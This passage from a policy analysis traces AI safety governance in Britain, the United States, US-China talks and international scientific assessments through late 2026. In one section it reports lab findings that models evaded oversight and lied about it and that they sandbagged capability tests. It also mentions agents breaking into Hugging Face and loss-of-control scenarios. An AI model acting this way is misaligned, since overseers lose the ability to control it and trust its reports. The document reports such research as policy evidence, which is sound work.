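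Later summits kept some of the earlier arrangements but dropped most of the warnings about catastrophe. In Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea obtained promises from 16 companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The Paris statement praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul but did not repeat the language about catastrophic harm or control. China signed it, but Britain and the United States refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. When G7 leaders met AI executives in June 2026, the governments' most detailed commitments on AI were about protecting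 children, and the wider discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings.

The shared diplomatic position reached at Bletchley did not last, because each new summit host could choose the subject and neither France nor India had an interest in repeating Sunak's.

### The institute's new name

Labour won the British election of July 2024, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. His government asked Clifford, who had helped to prepare a summit on catastrophic risk, for a plan to use AI for economic growth. Clifford delivered it in January 2025 and was by then helping ministers to build data centres. In February, days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

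When the Labour government renamed the institute, it said that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the institute further from the harms that Sunak's critics had wanted it to study, although the new name could be read as a sign that Labour had lost interest in AI catastrophe.

The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control. In May 2026 it published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, alongside research on how quickly their hacking ability was growing. It also kept its access to companies. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year.

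This access depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute is respected in both Washington and Brussels but, as the American think tank CEPA points out, it cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. This lack of power may have helped it survive. It brought Britain expertise and influence and was politically easy for a new minister to keep, whereas a licensing authority would have given companies a reason to lobby for its abolition.

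### The American order of 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI. It used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. At first the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time.

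The order also described the kind of model that worried the administration, one that could help people make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or allow "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last item is close to what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control, and including it put their belief into an American document with legal force.

People from the same network were involved in the order, but it is less clear how much of it they wrote. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile article in the Daily Beast, repeats a Politico report that the RAND Corporation heavily shaped the order. RAND is a research organisation where several of Adler's Cold War arms controllers had worked. According to the article, RAND received $25 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work on AI catastrophe. Christiano, who had advised Hogarth's taskforce,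 became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

Drafts showing that RAND's staff had supplied the passage on evading human control would be some of the best evidence of influence in either country. RAND has long advised the government on defence, so its involvement alone does not show that Open Philanthropy's money changed the order. The order's timing does not show this either, since officials were responding to the same new products as everybody else.

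A president can revoke an executive order at will, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. His administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

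Some of Trump's advisers rejected the scientists' warning. According to Fortune (2025), David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, claimed that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. The polling is weak evidence for Sacks's claim, because the two countries also differ in press freedom, economic experience and much else.

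### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 the Trump administration returned to the oversight of frontier AI, for different reasons. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary, multi-step process.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, uses classified tests to help decide how capable of hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The order states that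 nothing in this process authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, has only a consultative role. CAISI has its own testing agreements, made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Brookings notes that it is unclear whether the new process will connect to CAISI's testing.

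The order mainly cites cyber risk, followed by competition. It promises to harden American computer systems, protect intellectual property from adversaries and strengthen "our global AI dominance". It does not use the word "safety" or mention the risk that people might lose control of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the same two reasons. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses that new models can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help. The law firm Lewis Brisbois also attributes the administration's change of approach to the arrival of more capable models.

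Parts of the order resemble the London IDAIS statement of April 2026, in which scientists asked governments to test models for hacking ability and developers to give trusted defenders early access. But before the London meeting, Anthropic was already sharing its Mythos model only with selected organisations, so the administration could have copied the company's practice without reading the scientists' statement.

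Industry's influence on the executive order is easier to document, and no comparable record shows scientists changing the text. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days of access. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders. The lobbying firm BGR welcomed the result as "a workable starting point" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

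Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on the use of AI in national security. According to Brookings, it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company that refused certain military uses for fear of a catastrophe could therefore lose its government contracts.

### What lasted after the leaders had gone

The two countries kept much the same things and lost much the same things, even though Britain's governments were more sympathetic to the scientists.

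| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | Still testing models under its third prime minister; new name in 2025 | Kept by Trump; new name in 2025 |
| Senior staff | De Zoete, Sunak's adviser, is now one of the institute's directors | The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 |
| Testing by agreement | Early access to Mythos in 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024; three more companies in 2026 |
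| Legal duties | The 2023 policy created none for frontier developers | Trump revoked the 2023 reporting duty |
| Leaders' stated concern | Extinction under Sunak, growth under Starmer, loss of control under Burnham | Loss of control in the 2023 order, cyber risk in the 2026 order |

Testing lasted because ministers can support it whether they fear extinction, care only about hackers, or want a close relationship with AI companies. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a government still shares the scientists' belief. Legal duties would be better evidence, because a government has to overrule opponents to impose them.

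Britain still has no agreed plan for such duties. In October 2026 the government was struggling to decide how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). A month earlier, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords had asked Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, to support a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

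On 30 November, however, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was quoting the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, signed by the institute's directors. They argued that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which brings self-improvement without human involvement closer, and that nobody has reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. They said they were "highly uncertain" about the conclusion. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on principles that include human control and independent verification.

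The institute that Sunak created gave a prime minister from another party much the same warning three years later, and one of the two people who wrote the letter had advised Sunak. This is the clearest example of persistence in either country, and it fits Haas's account of institutionalisation. The United States has no equivalent, since CAISI only advises on the new process and its remit does not emphasise loss of control.

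Burnham may also have wanted the letter. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the letter is dated the next day, and his office published it on the day he quoted it to the committee, as the UK government's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) records. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He could have decided to act because of the attack and then looked for expert support. Even so, an attack by hackers does not by itself suggest that people might lose control of AI, and Burnham took that part of his warning from the institute. He plans to seek the agreement before the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*

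## What unofficial US-China talks contributed to official ones

Burnham cannot get a meaningful G20 agreement on AI without the United States and China. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. By then, experts from both countries had been meeting privately for about seven years to discuss AI and national security. These meetings gave officials a place to try out proposals and probably supplied some of the ideas. But the meetings continued while official talks stalled, so something else must explain why the governments made progress when they did.

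### How Track Two works

Think tanks and universities organise most Track Two meetings. According to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), American hosts include the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that has worked on exchanges with China since 1972. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a prominent Chinese host. Participants include academics, retired officers and former diplomats. They try to understand the other side and, where they can, agree on recommendations for both governments.

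Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, attended several such discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told NPR that people speak more candidly about sensitive issues because they do not have to reach a consensus that would become public. IDAIS participants, by contrast, leave with a joint statement. Track Two participants can admit a weakness or explore a concession without signing anything, but outsiders can learn little beyond what participants choose to recount.

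One series of unofficial US-China talks on AI and national security has lasted seven years. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two former White House officials who have taken part in it, drew on that experience in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). They discussed the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the prospects for new official talks.

Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) probably describes the same series, since 13 rounds at two a year would mean it began in 2019. More than 30 people met in Dubai in November 2025, including CISS's director, Da Wei, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, used scenarios to discuss how to manage them, and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". Comparing definitions is useful preparation for diplomacy, because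 officials who use that phrase for different dangers could sign the same statement and expect different things from it.

Some unofficial talks include serving officials, and diplomats call these Track 1.5. In August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, in Beijing. AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Officials who attend can take ideas directly to their ministries, but they may be less willing than private citizens to depart from their government's position.

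Sarah Beran has given the clearest account of how a proposal moves between unofficial and official talks. She was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council in 2022, when China cut off military talks over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Beran told NPR that the American side used unofficial "Track Two" dialogues to float ideas about how the talks might resume, including the topics and the rank of the participants. American officials then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military dialogue at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) counted this among the summit's most successful outcomes from the White House's point of view.

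Beran has a reason to speak well of Track Two, because she is about to become president of the National Committee. Her account is still better evidence than most praise of such meetings, because she describes what she did as an official and gives a sequence of steps that other participants could confirm or deny.

But in Haas's theory, experts tell officials what their state's interests are, and here American officials already knew what they wanted. They used the experts to find out which version of it China might accept, without risking a formal refusal. The case shows that Track Two can carry a message between governments, but not that the experts changed what either government wanted.

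### The nuclear statement of 2024

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement is the strongest claim to success for unofficial (Track Two) talks on AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on that topic.

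Shanahan knows what participants discussed, but he left the military in 2020 and did not negotiate the text. By saying "only possible", he is also making a claim about what would have happened without the talks, which is hard for anyone to know. Beran's story makes Shanahan's more plausible because it shows that American officials had used unofficial meetings to prepare an agreement with China a year earlier, though it does not show that they did so again.

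The American position in 2024 did not depend on Track Two. The Biden administration had already committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. China's agreement was the new element in Lima, so any effect of the unofficial talks would have to have been on China's decision. The talks could have let Chinese experts learn what Washington meant by "human control" and reassure their own officials that Washington was not using the phrase to seek wider limits on China's forces. An account from a Chinese negotiator, or notes of earlier meetings in which the two sides worked on similar wording, would be good evidence of this.

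China also gave up little by agreeing. Neither government was publicly seeking to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and the statement is a political declaration rather than a treaty. It does not define human control or provide for inspections, and it leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret radar warnings, choose targets or advise commanders. If an AI system warned of an attack, a president with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but might have little chance to question the warning.

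The two leaders said that they should develop military AI prudently but set no limits on it. The agreement also addresses only a small part of what worries the scientists who warn of AI catastrophe. For example, it does not cover a civilian system that escapes its developers' control.

### From Geneva to the Washington summit

In May 2024, six months before the Lima meeting, the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the talks made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

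The mismatch at Geneva is awkward for supporters of Track Two. Private discussions of AI and national security had been going on for about five years by then, and one of their main purposes is to let each side know what the other wants to talk about. Either the participants had not noticed the mismatch or the officials did not act on what they had learned. The same difference continued in later unofficial meetings where, according to NPR, Americans have tended to focus on cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, and the Chinese on the stability of their political system and self-reliance in hardware.

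Official talks returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* (2026). But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time that the US government had issued no similar statement.

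The two sides then took four months to settle the details. In July, sources told Reuters that the talks would take place before Xi's visit to the United States in September (Washington Examiner, 2026, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Former American officials were publicly arguing for the talks. Jeannette Chu, who once oversaw export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking would give Washington "visibility" into China's successes and failures (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). An official could accept that argument without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

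On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through "malicious campaigns", which Beijing denied. On the 20th, however, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

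The Washington summit ended on 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day in *Before the first AI crisis* that Trump and Xi had finished "without a formal AI agreement". But late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, a news report, sets the two governments' announcements side by side. The announcements are almost identical, so the governments had presumably negotiated the wording. Both state an intention to talk, but neither contains limits on AI development. They also use different terms for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"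 dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the ordinary term.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This continued the kind of contact that Beran had helped restore.

### What has happened to the incident channel

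Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

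Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee, which Beran will lead. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report of the speech. The choice of venue shows that the Track Two organisers are close to the officials running the dialogue, but not that they wrote the agenda.

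Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

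If Bessent's account is right, the principle that Biden and Xi applied to nuclear weapons has survived a change of president and now extends to other large operations. That would be an impressive result for the people who had promoted it in private. But Bessent was describing a conversation, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It may also require no change, since a general who approves an attack planned by AI counts as human involvement.

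The channel also has practical weaknesses. It works only if the other side answers, and Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the plan also lacked a role for private companies. This is a serious gap, because companies build and run the systems most likely to cause an incident, and a government can warn its rival only about incidents it has heard of. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company was better placed than the US government to know what they were doing.

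Several experts had proposed something similar before Bessent did. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University published a commentary on 14 May, as Trump met Xi in Beijing, calling for the two countries to share information on safety incidents and methods of testing models. In 2024, the IDAIS group in Venice had asked for international coordination of incident reporting. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need a system for classifying incidents, similar to what the experts in Dubai had been practising.

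Even so, officials trying to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding could easily have thought of the channel without any of these people. American and Soviet leaders had a hotline during the Cold War, and American and Chinese commanders have direct lines now. NPR's report on Track Two, published two days before Bessent announced the proposal, also gives little sign that participants in the talks expected an agreement. Experts thought the summit was unlikely to change the two countries' mistrust over AI. They may have been discreet, but one might expect people whose own proposal was about to succeed to sound more hopeful.

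### What experts recommended and what officials took up

Two studies from 2025 tried to identify subjects on which the United States and China could safely cooperate. In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 policy documents, in their original languages, from the two countries' governments and companies. They looked for risks that worried both sides and remedies that both favoured. They found considerable overlap on algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems and involving many different groups in governance.

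*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, examined whether joint research in a given area might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concluded that two areas looked suitable for cooperation, verification of claims about AI systems and shared protocols (agreed procedures for developing and handling the systems safely). Bengio was a co-author, so the study is not independent of the IDAIS statements that made similar proposals.

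| Topic | Unofficial source | What officials had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Track Two talks on military AI, according to Shanahan | Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024 |
| Warnings about incidents | Cai; the Venice IDAIS statement | Agreed to a channel but published no thresholds |
| Methods of testing models | Cai; shared protocols in Bucknall and colleagues | Bessent expected exchanges of best practices |
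| Verification | Bucknall and colleagues; the Venice IDAIS statement | Announced nothing |
| Transparency and reliability | Siddiqui and colleagues | Announced nothing specific |
| The meaning of "loss of control" | The Dubai dialogue | Endorsed human control in general terms |

Officials took up little of what Siddiqui and colleagues found. Their method identifies concerns that both governments have, but a shared concern does not always give them a reason to cooperate. For example, China can make its companies' algorithms more transparent without American help, but it would find it harder to protect itself alone from an American AI system that attacks computers across borders.

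Bucknall and colleagues came closer, because exchanging testing methods is a form of shared protocol. Neither government has taken up verification, which each would need before it could rely on the other's promise to limit its AI. Verification is more intrusive than a telephone line, since inspectors might have to examine chips or data centres. The matches in the table are also weak evidence that officials were following experts' advice, because experts had proposed so many topics that any agreement was likely to include some of them.

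Experts who know both governments still recommend starting small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at a Brookings discussion in October, Kyle Chan suggested the two sides begin by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, and on models that may behave differently when they detect a test. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now, arguing that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data negotiators would need. If Lewis is right, AI is still some way from where nuclear weapons were in the 1960s, when Adler's experts could at least give negotiators something both sides could count.

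### Why private talks were not enough

The unofficial dialogue on AI and national security has continued since about 2019, under three American administrations. In that time, official talks on AI began, lapsed for two years and then resumed. If the dialogue's influence was steady, it cannot by itself explain why the official talks started and stopped. The dialogue may have improved as participants got to know one another and saw more capable AI. Shanahan says he has recently noticed that the Chinese now regard AI as too important not to discuss, but he attributes this shift to advances in the technology and clearer risks rather than to the meetings.

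Chan's explanation is more political. He thinks even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. This fits Evangelista's account of centralised states, in which an idea can make no progress for years until the leader approves it. It also means a Chinese expert's agreement in a private meeting is a poor guide to what the government will do until the leadership has made its view known.

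Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, sees the same limit from the American side. He takes part in a Track Two dialogue on economics that includes AI, and he thinks such talks help policymakers understand the other country's views and likely reactions. They can also gain time and prepare new official contacts. But he told NPR that they need some support from both governments, and that "they're not going to solve the giant problems on their own". In September he saw a lack of leadership. Within ten days the two presidents agreed to a dialogue and a channel, which partly answered his complaint, but they left open most of the questions the experts had been discussing.

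## What international scientific assessments add

An open letter can show officials that some scientists are worried, but a scientific assessment should also show them what the evidence supports and where scientists disagree. An assessment may persuade officials who would ignore a campaign, because governments nominate or appoint some of the experts, the writers review published research, and people who doubt the danger take part alongside people who fear it.

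Two international assessments cover the risks of advanced AI. The governments at the Bletchley summit in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The report's first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 writers produced the second edition by summarising research published before December 2025. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil-society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel then commented on a fuller version. Governments and international organisations had nominated the panel's members. The writers did not have to accept anyone's comments, though, and they made no policy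 recommendations.

The senior advisers include Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to the 2023 survey's questions about extinction, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Sceptics like these have no reason to attend an IDAIS meeting, so their involvement makes the report better evidence of what researchers in general accept. The evidence is still limited, because an adviser can comment on a finding without agreeing with it.

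Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and the British government owns the copyright. British ministers who cite the report are therefore citing work that their own officials helped to produce.

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. Bengio and his colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because the UN panel would cover broader concerns. The report is now closer to the main concerns of the scientists who warn of catastrophe.

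### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues count control as lost only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. They think this would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that capability, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computing or a power grid.

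The assessments found early signs of the capabilities that AI systems would need to escape human control. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models did worse on tests of their abilities when they were told that high scores would restrict their use. But the systems of 2025 lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks they would need to rent computers and copy themselves. The assessments concluded that these systems could not cause a loss of control.

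An AI system could develop a harmful tendency without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. A more capable system that had learned the wrong goal might hide this or resist correction. But the assessment found too little evidence to tell whether today's small failures would become that serious.

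They also report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. An official can learn from this section what to watch for but can't judge from it how worried to be, because it includes no estimate of how likely loss of control is or how many experts hold each view.

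The section also dated quickly. The writers' evidence ended before December 2025, more than seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Which governments backed it

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries did so, including China but not the United States, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio confirmed in February that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were simply leaving another international project, as the United States had left the World Health Organization in January.

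American experts stayed in the network after the US government, one of its most important members, had left. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the 2026 edition, and researchers at American universities helped write it.

Backing the report requires little of a government, since nominating an adviser does not commit it to the findings. Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, focused on trust, adoption and prosperity, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, focused on inclusion and fair access to computing power. Neither mentioned loss of control. Vaishnaw did praise "if-then" safety commitments, which Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had proposed in their 2024 paper in *Science*. But he was describing the report's contents, and the phrase would be better evidence of influence if it appeared in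 an Indian regulation.

There are some signs that lawmakers have used the report. Brookings published a summary of a private discussion in July 2026 at which participants noted that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law. That combination is distinctive enough to suggest borrowing, but the summary does not identify the speakers or the law. According to the summary, California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw partly on the international report, though the state had commissioned its own expert report as well. California's rules are binding, unlike most of what the scientists' networks have helped to produce.

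### The UN panel

IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* traces the idea for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to an advisory body that the UN secretary-general set up in 2023. The same body proposed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and member states appointed them. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

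The members took up their posts in February 2026 and, according to Ressa, wrote their first report in about a month and a half. A fuller report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years for each assessment cycle, which allows much more review but would be far too slow for AI.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, states that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of such violations is accumulating. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also covers health, jobs, children's safety and the concentration of computing power in a few countries.

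Ressa called the panel's report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because scientists from so many countries had to agree on it. The panel's members include a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli, so their agreement means more than another statement by people who already work together. But the panel's report does not independently confirm the International AI Safety Report, which it cites several times. Besides Bengio, two panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are among the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

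The General Assembly barred the panel from examining military AI, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command, where the United States and China have the most reason to distrust each other. As in Ikenberry's case, the experts agreed on issues outside the sharpest political conflict.

The panel makes no policy recommendations. At the launch briefing, Bengio told a reporter that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". Another journalist later said that the IPCC had spent years describing climate science without much effect, and asked whether the AI panel should go further. Bengio replied that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences, according to the United Nations transcript. Ressa said that avoiding recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

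The members do not always keep to this rule. They write that discussions between governments, companies and scientists need to be more sustained, and call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. A government that wanted to keep AI policy out of the UN would probably read that as a recommendation.

### Whether the panel is independent

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that readers cannot tell how far states, donors or companies influenced the panel. The panel lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation whose money comes from technology. It does not disclose how much each gave or what conditions they set, and it publishes no declarations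 of its members' interests. Its secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policy goals.

Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want it to publish its methods, its members' interests and its disagreements, and to set up a conflict-of-interest committee. They also want donors to pay into a common fund so that no government pays for particular work. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so this criticism comes from someone who supported the idea.

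Their strongest point is about disagreement. The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists differ, but its members present a "broad consensus". Their executive summary leaves out the experts who think loss of control is implausible, although Bengio's other team had reported that view five months earlier. The panel does list areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and the risk that it helps terrorists start a pandemic, but the list omits loss of control, even though experts disagree sharply about it.

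Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they object that the panel gives catastrophic risk too much prominence, because the panel's executive summary covers child abuse images, mental health and misinformation before catastrophe.

The panel's design offers some protection from state influence. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that developing countries wanted governments to have a channel for guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Governments do not have to approve the panel's text, whereas they approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio said people who had watched the IPCC's negotiations advised him to keep science and policy apart.

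A government that has approved a sentence about climate change cannot easily disown it later. But because the AI panel is independent, governments can ignore its findings without contradicting anything they have agreed to, so the findings are weak evidence of what governments believe.

### What governments put first

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN had spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society, and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, reports that only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use AI. Most other groups put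 safety first.

This is the clearest numerical comparison between governments and everyone else, but it measures something broader than concern about catastrophe. The questionnaire asked respondents to choose up to four priorities from a list of seven, but did not ask them to rank their choices. CCG and GNI (2026), two organisations that work on digital policy, reproduce it in their joint submission. The top theme in each group was presumably the one that the most members chose. If 80 of 100 governments had chosen capacity-building and 78 had chosen safety, capacity-building would have come first even though most governments had chosen both. IT-Online does not report the size of the gap or how many governments replied.

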